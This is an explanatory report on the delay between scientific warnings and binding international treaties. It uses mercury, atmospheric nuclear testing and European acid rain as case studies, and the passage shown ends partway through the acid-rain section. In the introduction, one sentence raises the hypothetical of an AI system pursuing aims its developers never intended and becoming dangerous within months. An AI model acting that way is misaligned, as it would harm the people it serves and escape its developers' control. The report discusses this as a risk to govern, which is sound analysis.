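# How long the world takes to turn scientific warnings into binding international action, and what that implies for fast-moving AI risks

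## What counts as a warning, a binding agreement and an effect?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists have found several human activities that do damage far beyond the country where they take place. Nuclear tests spread fallout, power stations acidify lakes in neighbouring countries, and industrial gases thin the ozone layer worldwide. No government can end such a danger alone, so governments have mostly responded with treaties, in which states accept limits on themselves and their industries. Years or decades usually pass between the first serious warning and the agreement, and more years pass before the agreement changes anything in the air, the water or human bodies.

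The delay between a scientific warning and binding international action matters because damage continues in the meantime and some of it is permanent. Each danger has a *window for action*, which is the time between a credible warning and the point after which nobody can prevent or reverse the harm. A treaty that takes thirty years may be soon enough if the window is a century but too late if it is ten years. The same comparison applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers fear that a system pursuing aims its developers never intended could become dangerous within months or a few years. To compare a delay with a window, we need to know when the delay began and ended, and most treaties have several defensible dates for each.

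### Warnings, limits and effects

A *credible warning* is the first public statement of a danger by qualified scientists who have evidence or a worked-out mechanism, and whom other experts take seriously. Doctors who report an unexplained illness have not yet given a credible warning, because they cannot say what to stop.

A *joint assessment* is a review by an official or international body that most governments accept as the state of the science. It usually comes well after the warning. Kummer Peiry (2021), in *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations*, drew on her own part in several treaty negotiations to describe how research sometimes needed many years to produce results that other scientists recognised, and policymakers then needed more time to accept them. Where some states thought the evidence too thin for a treaty, UN bodies sometimes ordered an assessment to settle whether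 it was sufficient. In 1996 an intergovernmental forum reviewed twelve long-lived toxic chemicals and found enough evidence to justify international action. The Stockholm Convention on those chemicals followed in 2001.

*Binding limits* are treaty obligations that require states to stop or cut a defined activity. Many international texts fall short of this, some because they are not binding at all. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an instrument is a treaty if it is in writing, is governed by international law, is made by states or international organisations with treaty-making power, and is intended by its parties to create legal rights and duties. A text's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only set out aspirations. Other texts are binding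 but limit nothing, because they oblige states only to cooperate, do research or report. A government can comply fully with such a treaty without reducing its country's emissions.

The *warning-to-treaty interval* runs from the credible warning to when states adopt the first binding limits. The *treaty-to-effect interval* runs from then to a measured change in the danger itself, such as less of the pollutant in the air or fewer people ill. New laws and falling sales are signs that a treaty is working, but they do not count as an effect. Part of the second interval is outside anyone's control because of *physical inertia*, the delay between the end of a harmful activity and the recovery of whatever it harmed. This delay can continue for decades after states adopt a treaty. States adopted the ozone treaties in the 1980s, and according to Kummer Peiry, the ozone layer should return to its 1980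 level between 2050 and 2070.

### The life of a treaty

A treaty begins with a mandate, a decision by an authorised body that states will negotiate. For nearly all environmental treaties, that body has been the governing organ of a UN organisation, most often the Governing Council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Typically, one or a few committed countries propose the mandate and look for co-sponsors in other regions. If opposition is strong, states tend to first have one group consider whether a treaty is needed and a later group write it.

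Governments then negotiate in a committee open to all of them. The rules of procedure allow votes, but in practice environmental negotiators work by consensus. Kummer Peiry notes that this lets a small minority, or a single country with enough power, block the outcome.

*Adoption* is the moment when negotiators settle the final text. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), they can do so by consensus or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. The treaty's limits do not yet legally bind anyone at this point, though news reports often treat adoption as the end of the process.

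For most multilateral treaties, signing places no positive obligations on a state, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). By signing, the state indicates that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It formally consents to be bound through *ratification*. The time between signature and ratification lets governments win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty will require, but there is generally no deadline. Even after a parliament votes to approve the treaty, the government must deposit a document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General, to complete ratification.

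*Entry into force* is the date from which a treaty is legally binding, but only on the states that have joined it. The text usually sets the condition, most simply a number of ratifications. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed only six. The wait can be long even for uncontroversial texts. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the source of most of the rules in the last few paragraphs, dates from 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, for treaties that involve international organisations, was still not in force when the UN published its handbook on final clauses in 2003.

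Once the law is in place, governments write the obligations into national rules and enforce them, companies and citizens change what they do, and eventually the danger shrinks. These three steps are the hardest to date because no custodian records when they happen.

Many environmental agreements go through much of this sequence twice. States that agree that a problem exists but not on what to do about it first adopt a *framework convention*, a treaty that sets goals and institutions and leaves the limits to later agreements. The limits are often in a later treaty under the convention, usually a *protocol*. The standard example is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, which had no concrete measures until the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added them. According to the United Nations guide, this method simplifies and speeds up treaty-making. It can also mislead anyone measuring delay,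 because the convention gets more ceremony even though the protocol contains the important obligation. The warning-to-treaty interval for ozone therefore ends in 1987.

### Six dates, and mercury as a trial run

Six dates are enough to compare dangers: the credible warning, the joint assessment, the mandate to negotiate, the adoption of the first binding limits, entry into force, and the first measured effect. The list excludes signature because signing an agreement imposes no limits.

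Mercury is a good test case because its record is fairly complete and shows how much the choice of dates matters. In 1956, people in the Japanese fishing town of Minamata fell ill with failing sight and loss of muscle control. The cause was methylmercury in the fish they ate, which came from mercury that a chemical plant discharged into the bay. The Minamata Convention on Mercury, named after the town, restricts trade in the metal and bans it from a range of products. The convention sets these limits itself, so it didn't need a separate protocol.

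| Date | Mercury | What filled the time before it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | 1956 or some years later | Finding the cause |
| Joint assessment | 2002 | Further research; getting governments to look at it together |
| Mandate to negotiate | February 2009 | Arguing over whether to have a treaty |
| Adoption of binding limits | 10 October 2013 | Preparing and bargaining over the text |
| Entry into force | 16 August 2017 | Approval in enough individual states |
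| First measured effect | No official finding by October 2026 | National rules, changed behaviour, physical inertia |

Even the first row's warning date is uncertain. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 October 2013* (2013), from a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, dates the identification of the illness's cause to 1956. EcoPortal's *La ONU señala que el comercio mundial de mercurio se desacelera* (2026) places only the first cases in that year and the explanation several years later. If EcoPortal is right, the credible warning came after 1956. A few years hardly change an interval of more than fifty, but for a faster danger the same ambiguity could be as long as the interval itself.

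The middle of the record is better documented. In February 2001 UNEP's Governing Council, on the initiative of the United States, ordered a global assessment of mercury. The assessment, published in 2002, concluded that international action was necessary, and Norway and Switzerland proposed a treaty the next year (Eriksen and Perrez, *The Minamata Convention*, 2014). Other governments disagreed. China and India argued that a treaty would infringe their right to economic development, and the council settled at first for technical assistance and a voluntary partnership. Switzerland tried again in 2007, this time with The Gambia, Iceland and Senegal, and two years later the council gave a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The negotiating committee first met in Stockholm from 7 to 11 June 2010, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. UNITAR (2015), the UN's training institute, dates the agreement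 on the text to 19 January 2013, nine months before the treaty was formally adopted at a ceremony in Japan.

How long, then, did the world take to act on mercury?

| Clock starts with | Years to adoption (2013) | Years to entry into force (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Illness at Minamata, 1956 | 57 | 61 |
| A victim at the first UN environment conference, 1972 | 41 | 45 |
| Order for a global assessment, February 2001 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
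| First proposal of a treaty, 2003 | 10 | 14 |
| Mandate to negotiate, February 2009 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| First negotiating session, June 2010 | 3.3 | 7.2 |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the longest time to adoption is about seventeen times the shortest. The count from 1956 covers the whole period in which people were still being exposed after the harm had appeared. Norway and Switzerland first proposed a treaty 47 years into that period, so negotiation accounts for only a small part of it. The count from 1972 starts when governments saw evidence of the harm in person, though none of them was yet considering a mercury treaty. IISD's *The Incremental Approach to Governing Mercury* recounts how Shinobu Sakamoto, fifteen years old and disabled by methylmercury before birth, travelled to the conference in Stockholm that year.

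Counting from 2001 measures how long governments took once they had formally asked whether mercury was a global problem, but leaves out whatever kept them from asking earlier. The counts from 2009 and 2010 cover only the talks, and a diplomat would naturally quote them. In his introduction to the convention text published by the United Nations, Fernando Lugris of the negotiating committee wrote of "more than three years of intensive work". On the day the convention entered into force, UNEP (2017) described it as coming "more than 40 years after the tragedy that it honours". The gap was 61 years, so the description is true, but it reads more like a count from the 1970s. By choosing the start date, someone can say the treaty took 57 years to show that treaties are hopeless, or three to defend them.

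The remedy is to set a rule for the starting point before looking at the result. The warning-to-treaty interval always starts at the credible warning, because that is when people first knew enough to act. The report also lists the dates of the assessment and the mandate, so readers who prefer a later start can measure from those instead. For mercury, the interval is somewhat over half a century, which is slow compared with some other treaties that took much less time.

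It is just as hard to date a treaty's effect. In November 2025 the convention's parties had still not completed their first evaluation of whether it works. In Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/14* (2025) they asked their two expert groups to continue, with the outcome due at the next conference. Without that evaluation, claims about the convention's effect conflict. In EnviroNews Nigeria's *Minamata Convention marks eight years of global progress to make mercury history* (2025), its executive secretary, Monika Stankiewicz, credited it with lower industrial demand and lower emissions. She may be right, but her position means she is not an independent source. *Controlar la contaminación por mercurio, un compromiso global*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, describes mercury pollution as rising because of small-scale gold mining, waste incineration and the burning of fossil fuels.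 Its main figure, a rise in the mercury that rivers carry from 390 to about 1,000 tonnes a year, compares the present with 1850 and so cannot show what has happened since 2017. According to EcoPortal, UNEP reported in October 2026 that the mercury trade had slowed. That is a change in behaviour which may well lead to an effect, but thirteen years after the treaty's adoption, the treaty-to-effect interval for mercury has no agreed end.

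### The trouble with hindsight

There is a deeper problem with the credible warning, which is that people pick it out afterwards. A historian who already knows that mercury in fish can cripple an unborn child will search backwards until he finds the first person who said so. At the time, that statement had to compete with other explanations and with other alarms, some of them mistaken. Few people compile a chronology for a scare that came to nothing. The warnings that anyone remembers are therefore mostly the ones that proved right, and against such a list every year of delay looks like negligence, although governments and scientists spent part of it finding out which warnings to believe. (Studying only the dangers that ended in a treaty adds a further bias of its own.)

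Requiring that other experts took the warning seriously at the time helps somewhat, because it excludes warnings that nobody believed until events proved them right. But the sample still leaves out false alarms. The interval therefore measures how long states took to act on a correct warning, and nobody yet knows whether a warning about a future danger is correct.

States occasionally act without scientific evidence of damage. Kummer Peiry's example is the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, on genetically modified organisms. African countries led by Ethiopia pressed for it on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of proof is no reason to wait when the possible harm is serious. UNEP convened a first panel of experts in 1993, so the process took about seven years. It is doubtful that this treaty had a credible warning as defined above, so any warning-to-treaty interval would have to be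 measured from a concern instead. The dates don't show whether the protocol was foresight or an unnecessary burden.

Invoking precaution did not guarantee speed, either. UNEP's council also invoked the precautionary approach when it ordered the mercury assessment in 2001, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *A Brief History of the International Negotiations on Mercury*. That was 45 years after the first cases at Minamata, and the treaty followed more than twelve years later.

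## How long did it take to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere?

States took about nine years to agree on limits for nuclear tests in the atmosphere, compared with more than half a century for mercury. They did so even though the tests were part of the most closely guarded military programmes of the Cold War. Between 1945 and 1980, five countries set off 543 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), a review by the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Their combined force was 440 megatons, roughly 34,000 times that of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

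### How fallout reaches people

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, and many of the fragments are radioactive. The fireball carries them upwards, and they later come down as *fallout*. If a bomb explodes on the ground, about half of the strontium-90 it produces lands at the test site or within a few thousand kilometres downwind. If it explodes high in the air, winds spread all of the debris. Large bombs push much of it into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it can stay for a few months to two years before settling across a whole hemisphere. UNSCEAR estimates that strontium-90 spent a little over a year in the atmosphere on average.

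The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union in 1953. Explosions of more than one megaton eventually produced over 90 per cent of the energy that atmospheric tests released by splitting atoms, so the hydrogen bomb made fallout a worldwide problem.

Scientists worried most about strontium-90 and carbon-14. Strontium-90 behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from soil and grass into milk and from milk into bones, especially those of growing children. Half of it remains after 29 years. Carbon-14 forms when neutrons from an explosion hit nitrogen in the air. It becomes part of the carbon dioxide that plants absorb, ends up in everything people eat, and lasts for thousands of years.

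In 1958 the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov used carbon-14 to answer American physicists who hoped to build a "clean" bomb without fallout. Any nuclear explosion in the air makes carbon-14, however clean the bomb. Sakharov calculated that even a clean one-megaton explosion would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years. That figure is uncertain because it depended on the risk models of the time and on a future world population of thirty billion.

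### When did the warning become credible?

Stafford Warren, chief physician of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was already arguing in 1947 that atmospheric tests would damage health. Dwight Eisenhower, then the US Army's chief of staff, rejected his case and sided with James Conant, a chemist from the same project, who doubted claims that were still theoretical.

The evidence came on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected. Fallout spread over more than 11,000 square kilometres, including inhabited atolls, and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. UNSCEAR puts the highest dose among 245 exposed islanders at 1.9 sieverts, enough to cause radiation sickness. Debris from a Soviet test also drifted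 over Japan that year.

The interval starts in March 1954 because other scientists began to accept Warren's arguments after Bravo. This choice is slightly awkward, since Bravo was an accident rather than a scientist's statement, and Warren had been right all along. Starting in 1947 would add seven years.

In 1952, during those seven years, Vannevar Bush, who had helped launch the Manhattan Project, urged the US government to seek a test ban with the Soviet Union before exploding a hydrogen bomb. He was more concerned about arms control than health. If he had succeeded and the ban had held, most of the world's fallout would have been prevented.

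### Four years before the talks

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing within weeks of Bravo. President Eisenhower's National Security Council dismissed the idea as "not practical". On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a test ban to a UN disarmament committee of five states, as part of a plan to cut conventional armies and eventually abolish nuclear weapons. The United States refused to consider it without wider controls.

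For the next three years, the main dispute was what else a ban should include. The United States wanted to tie it to a halt in producing material for bombs, while the Soviet Union came to insist on a test ban by itself. Each government also had tests it wanted to finish. Britain quietly resisted a ban until it had tested its own hydrogen bombs and secured access to American nuclear information.

Meanwhile, American public support for a test ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against testing, which more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries signed, including 219 in the Soviet Union. In the Baby Tooth Survey, American scientists and volunteers collected children's milk teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. Teeth keep the strontium they absorb as they form, so the measurements showed children's past exposure. The survey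 found a significant build-up, which showed parents that their own children had absorbed fallout.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicist Edward Teller replied that fallout was fairly harmless at the doses Americans received. They also argued that the Soviet Union would test in secret and overtake the United States. President Eisenhower heard mostly from their side until late 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and he set up a science advisory committee in response. Its members favoured a ban, and in spring 1958 they concluded that a system to detect secret tests could work. Eisenhower dropped the link between a test ban and weapons production and invited the Soviet Union to technical talks. He said privately that continuing to resist a ban would leave his country in "moral isolation".

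In 1958, UNSCEAR published its first report, a joint assessment of the health danger from fallout. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits that report with laying the scientific grounds for the eventual treaty, though the credit may be generous because the booklet draws mainly on UNSCEAR's work. By 1958, governments were arguing less about whether fallout was harmful than about whether they could detect secret tests.

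### Could anyone hide a test?

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to answer that question. They compared four methods of detection: sound waves, seismic waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests were the difficult case because they can look like small earthquakes. The Americans wanted 650 monitoring posts and the Soviets about 100. By the end of August the two sides had agreed on 160 to 170 posts on land and ten at sea, with flights over the site of any suspicious event. The scientists expected this system to detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, and atmospheric explosions down to one. They did not decide who would staff the posts or when foreign inspectors could visit a site.

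This was enough for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to open formal negotiations in Geneva on 31 October 1958. They agreed to stop testing during the talks, but first they hurried to finish the tests they had planned. The Americans carried out at least 54 tests in September and October, and the Soviets 14.

The moratorium was voluntary and had no means of enforcement, but it had a larger effect than many treaties. UNSCEAR estimates that the world's average yearly dose from fallout fell by more than two-thirds between 1958 and 1960, before governments had agreed to any binding limits.

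The negotiations went less well. Early in 1959, American scientists concluded from their latest underground tests that the Geneva system would miss any explosion below 20 kilotons, which is more than the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Further analysis suggested that a state could muffle a 300-kiloton explosion to look like one kiloton. Another American panel found that even on-site inspectors would struggle to prove that a test had taken place. The Soviet delegates called the new data a ruse and regarded foreign inspectors as spies. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed number of inspections a year, and the two sides then argued over the number. The Americans asked for about twenty and the Soviets offered three.

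In April 1959 Eisenhower tried to get around the problem by proposing to ban atmospheric tests at once and keep talking about the rest. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called this a "dishonest deal" and turned it down.

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to a broader treaty in spring 1960. The Americans proposed to ban all tests that the Geneva system could verify, and the Soviets accepted most of the terms, provided that both sides also stopped small underground tests for a few years. Then in May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The planned Paris summit and the joint research on detection both collapsed. John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, tried again with a secret offer of fifteen inspections a year, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three.

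In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and the United States followed. 1961 and 1962 were the two heaviest years of atmospheric testing on record, measured by explosive force.

### Ten days in Moscow

In October 1962, Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. After the crisis, both leaders wanted some kind of agreement, but they still could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev again offered three a year, and the Americans would not go below seven. In July 1963, Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and settled the text on 25 July.

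The negotiators could move this quickly because they left out underground tests, the only kind that had required inspectors. An explosion in the air or the sea releases debris and sound that cross borders, so each government could detect the others' tests with its own instruments from outside their territory. The Geneva experts had thought tests in space impractical to detect, but the negotiators accepted that risk. Only three governments had to agree, and they gave up little militarily because their weapons laboratories could continue their work underground.

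The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It needed ratification only by those three states and entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after they signed it.

The bargain closely resembled the one Eisenhower had offered in April 1959. Governments therefore spent more than four of the nine years trying for a fuller ban, and tests in that period produced the worst fallout. In hindsight, it seems the world should have taken the smaller deal, but people who held out for a complete ban reasonably feared that a partial one would remove the public pressure for anything more. States did not adopt a complete ban until 1996.

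### How quickly the fallout declined

UNSCEAR has reconstructed the average dose that people worldwide received each year from atmospheric tests:

| Year | Average dose (millionths of a sievert) | Atmospheric testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 60 | Heavy until the end of October |
| 1960 | 19 | Moratorium, apart from French tests |
| 1962 | 110 | Soviet and American tests resumed |
| 1963 | 113 | Treaty; earlier debris still coming down |
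| 1964 | 69 | Treaty in force |
| 1965 | 45 | Treaty in force |
| 1970 | 22 | French and Chinese tests |
| 1980 | 11 | Last Chinese test |
| 1999 | 5.5 | None |

The dose fell by 39 per cent in the first full year of the treaty and by about 80 per cent by 1970. The treaty did not cause all of the early decline, because the big test series had ended in 1962 and most of their debris would have settled by 1964 anyway. But it kept the two largest testers from resuming, as they had after the previous pause. That resumption raised the dose from 29 in 1961 to 110 in 1962.

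Strauss and Teller had a point about the average dose. Natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays give a person about 2,400 millionths of a sievert a year on average, according to 2008 UNSCEAR figures in *電離放射線による世界の平均被ばく線量*, a summary by the Japanese nuclear industry association JAIF. Even in 1963, fallout added less than 5 per cent to that. But doses varied widely. Among 180,000 people who lived near the Nevada test site, the worst affected received 60,000 to 90,000 millionths of a sievert in total, mostly from a few tests. A tiny extra risk to each of three billion people can also add up to many deaths, though nobody can identify the victims.

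Carbon-14 took longer to decline. In the northern hemisphere, its level in the air reached almost double the natural amount in 1963 and 1964, then fell steadily as the oceans and plants absorbed it. Hajdas (2025), in an overview of carbon-14 dating, reports that the excess was detectable until 2021. Part of the decline came from burning fossil fuels, which contain almost no carbon-14 and so dilute what the tests left in the air.

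Carbon-14 from the tests also remains in the environment. UNSCEAR estimates that people will receive more than 60 per cent of the total dose from atmospheric testing after the year 2200, in very small yearly amounts. This is an extreme case of physical inertia, and no treaty could have shortened it once the bombs had exploded.

### France, China and the move underground

France and China did not sign the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Together they account for about 7 per cent of the explosive force of all atmospheric tests, so the treaty had a large effect without them. But from 1968 to 1988, most of the new strontium-90 fallout in the northern hemisphere came from Chinese tests. Atmospheric testing ended 26 years after Bravo and 17 years after the treaty.

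The treaty did not slow the arms race either. The nuclear powers carried out 499 tests in the eighteen years before they signed it and 436 in the ten years after, and almost all of the later tests were underground. Underground tests only occasionally release radioactive material into the air, so the move was a success for public health, but it failed to stop the development of new weapons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground tests at 150 kilotons, but that treaty did not enter into force until December 1990.

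### The comprehensive ban, still waiting after thirty years

The end of the Cold War made a complete ban possible. On 19 November 1993, the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to have the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva, write one (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). Talks began in January 1994. The conference works by consensus, and in August 1996 it failed to agree on the text. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, where a large majority adopted it on 10 September 1996. The negotiation took less than three years, compared with nearly five for the partial ban.

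The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It enters into force 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, which had nuclear reactors when the treaty was negotiated and might therefore have been able to build a bomb. The rule was meant to include every potential nuclear power, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but it was still not in force because nine of the 44 were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

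France and China never joined the 1963 partial test ban. If the treaty had required their ratification, it would not be in force today.

Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. The main powers have observed voluntary moratoria since the 1990s, though France interrupted its own with six tests in 1995 and 1996. Since the comprehensive treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested, most recently North Korea in 2017. The treaty's monitoring network is about 90 per cent complete and detected all six North Korean explosions. The difficulty of detecting tests blocked agreement in 1959, but it is now a much smaller obstacle than states' refusal to ratify before their rivals do.

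A voluntary halt is also easier to end, as the return to testing in 1961 showed. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still spoke of preventing a resumption, and she warned that one test could set off others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked nuclear-armed states to keep their moratoria and bring the test ban treaty into force, in a message printed in full in Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General António Guterres Calls on Nuclear States to Halt Tests* (2026).

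### The six dates

The treaty on atmospheric testing came nine years and five months after the warning, and its effect followed about one year later. No UN body issued a formal mandate, so the table uses the day the three powers opened talks.

| Date | Atmospheric nuclear tests | What filled the time before it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | March 1954 | Doubts about a danger that was still theoretical |
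| Joint assessment | 1958 | Research on fallout and health |
| Mandate to negotiate | 31 October 1958 | Arguing over wider disarmament; finishing planned tests |
| Adoption of binding limits | 25 July 1963 | The dispute over detecting underground tests |
| Entry into force | 10 October 1963 | Ratification by three states |
| First measured effect | 1964 | Earlier debris settling out of the stratosphere |

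## How long did it take to limit acid rain in Europe and North America?

European governments took almost eighteen years to agree on binding limits for the pollution that causes acid rain, about twice as long as the nuclear powers took to agree on atmospheric tests. A Swedish scientist warned of the problem in 1967, and the first treaty with limits followed in 1985. The pollution came from ordinary power stations, factories and vehicles, and the countries that would have to pay to clean them up were mostly not the ones whose fish were dying.

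### How smoke becomes acid

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when they burn. Furnaces and engines also get hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine into nitrogen oxides. Over hours and days, these gases react in the air to form sulphuric and nitric acid, which fall in rain and snow or settle directly on the ground. A fall of one point on the pH scale means ten times as much acid, so rain with a pH of 4.6 is ten times as acidic as clean rain, which has a pH of about 5.6.

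Wind can carry the acid hundreds or even thousands of kilometres before it lands. Tall chimneys cleaned the air in nearby towns by releasing the smoke higher up, where it travelled further.

The damage from acid rain depends on the ground it falls on. Soil rich in lime neutralises acid, but the thin soil over granite in much of Scandinavia does so poorly. As that soil acidifies, it releases aluminium, which is toxic to fish and tree roots.

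### The warning of 1967

On 24 October 1967, the soil scientist Svante Odén warned the public about acid rain in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter, calling it an "insidious chemical warfare" among European nations (IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, *Acid Rain*, 2018). Rain and surface water had become much more acidic over the previous decade, and Odén blamed Europe's growing emissions of sulphur dioxide. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces his evidence to monitoring that Hans Egnér began in Sweden in 1947 to find out how much rain fertilised crops. The monitoring network spread across Europe from 1954. Odén added his own measurements of lakes and rivers, and published the full case in 1968.

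Other scientists had seen the problem before Odén. The Scottish chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852 and later gave it its name, but almost every later researcher ignored his work. In 1927 the Norwegian professor Knut Dahl suggested that acid water was killing fish. Eville Gorham worked out much of the modern explanation in England and Canada between 1955 and 1963, and met what he called a "thundering silence". A warning counts as credible here only if other experts took it seriously, so the interval starts with Odén. Starting with Gorham would make it up to twelve years longer.

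According to *A chronology of global air quality*, much of the Swedish reaction to Odén's article was critical, partly because scientists still understood little of the atmospheric chemistry, but further analysis by his colleagues strongly supported him. The Swedish government didn't wait for that analysis and, within weeks of the article, raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly Western industrial states.

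Delegates on the OECD's air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys could solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, changed their minds with evidence from nuclear testing. Scientists had observed radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests travelling between continents, so sulphur could plausibly travel between European countries.

### Working out who polluted whom

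Sweden prepared a case study on acid rain for the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm. A team under the meteorologist Bert Bolin estimated how much of the sulphur falling on Sweden came from abroad, what damage it did and what it would cost to control. They calculated that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within fifty years if emissions kept growing as they had. The conference received the study well, though parts of it drew criticism.

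Other governments still doubted that foreign smoke was responsible, so the OECD organised a programme to measure it, which ran from 1972 to 1977. Eleven countries took part. According to NILU, the Norwegian air research institute that coordinated the work, 76 stations reported daily. Scientists combined the measurements with national emissions data and models of the winds to produce a table, which participants called a "blame matrix", showing where each country's sulphur landed.

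In 1977, ten years after Odén's article, the OECD published the joint assessment, concluding that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. Some governments still argued about the amounts. Meanwhile, a Norwegian research programme on forests and fish helped convince scientists that sulphur from far away was acidifying lakes and killing trout and salmon, but its researchers found no significant evidence of damage to Norwegian forests.

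### A convention without limits

In November 1979, countries from both sides of the Cold War adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. Norway and Sweden had wanted it to require cuts, but Britain and West Germany, the largest emitters of sulphur dioxide in Western Europe, refused. The parties promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible" (quoted in Isaksen 2018, *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*). The convention entered into force in March 1983. Because it was a framework convention that didn't require specific cuts, this report doesn't count it as the end of the interval between scientific warning and binding action.

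West Germany dropped its opposition to international emission cuts in 1982 out of concern for its own forests. In 1980 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich had warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests. His long-term measurements in the Solling hills showed that pollution had changed the soil chemistry and released aluminium. Newspapers published many photographs of dying forests, especially from the border area between Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal. In 1983 the West German government ordered large power stations to clean their exhaust gases.

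The evidence that acid rain damaged forests was weaker than the evidence that it killed fish. Grennfelt and colleagues describe the forest alarms as often exaggerated. Surveys found thinning treetops, but researchers struggled to show that acid was the cause, or the only one. West Germany had resisted a well-supported warning about Scandinavian lakes for years, but it acted within about two years on a less certain warning about its own forests. Damage at home seems to have influenced it more than the quality of the evidence.

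Britain held out for longer, arguing that the science did not yet justify the cost of cleaning its power stations. A law journal article, *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983), already described the British and West German approaches as dramatically different.

### From equal cuts to critical loads

Countries that wanted to cut sulphur emissions formed a "club" within the convention and turned their target into the Helsinki Protocol, which opened for signature on 8 July 1985 and contained the first binding limits. Each party had to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. Twenty-one countries signed, but Britain, Poland, Greece and Ireland did not (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007, *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*), and neither did the United States.

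A cut of 30 per cent was easy to negotiate, but it had little to do with what lakes or forests needed. In 1988 the parties decided to base future limits on *critical loads*, the largest amounts of pollution that ecosystems can receive without significant harm. To calculate a lake's critical load, scientists choose something to protect, usually fish, find the water chemistry at which it begins to suffer, and work out how much acid the lake can receive before it reaches that point. Each country mapped the critical loads on its territory. Comparing these maps with the acid that fell showed which areas were receiving too much.

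Computer models then calculated the cheapest combination of national cuts that would reduce the excess by a chosen amount. A country upwind of sensitive lakes might have to cut more than one whose smoke drifted out to sea. The idea first came up in 1982, at the request of industry and negotiators, and scientists were sceptical until a series of workshops persuaded them. Governments used it for the Oslo Protocol of 1994, which Britain joined and which gave each country its own emissions ceiling. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 extended the method to several pollutants at once.

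| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Years between | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva convention | 1979 | 1983 | 3.3 | Cooperation, no limits |
| Helsinki Protocol | 1985 | 1987 | 2.2 | Sulphur 30% below 1980 by 1993 |
| Sofia Protocol | 1988 | 1991 | 2.3 | Nitrogen oxides back to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 |
| Oslo Protocol | 1994 | 1998 | 4.1 | National sulphur ceilings from critical loads |
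| Gothenburg Protocol | 1999 | 2005 | 5.5 | Ceilings for sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and organic vapours |
| Gothenburg amendment | 2012 | 2019 | About 7 | New ceilings; fine particles added |

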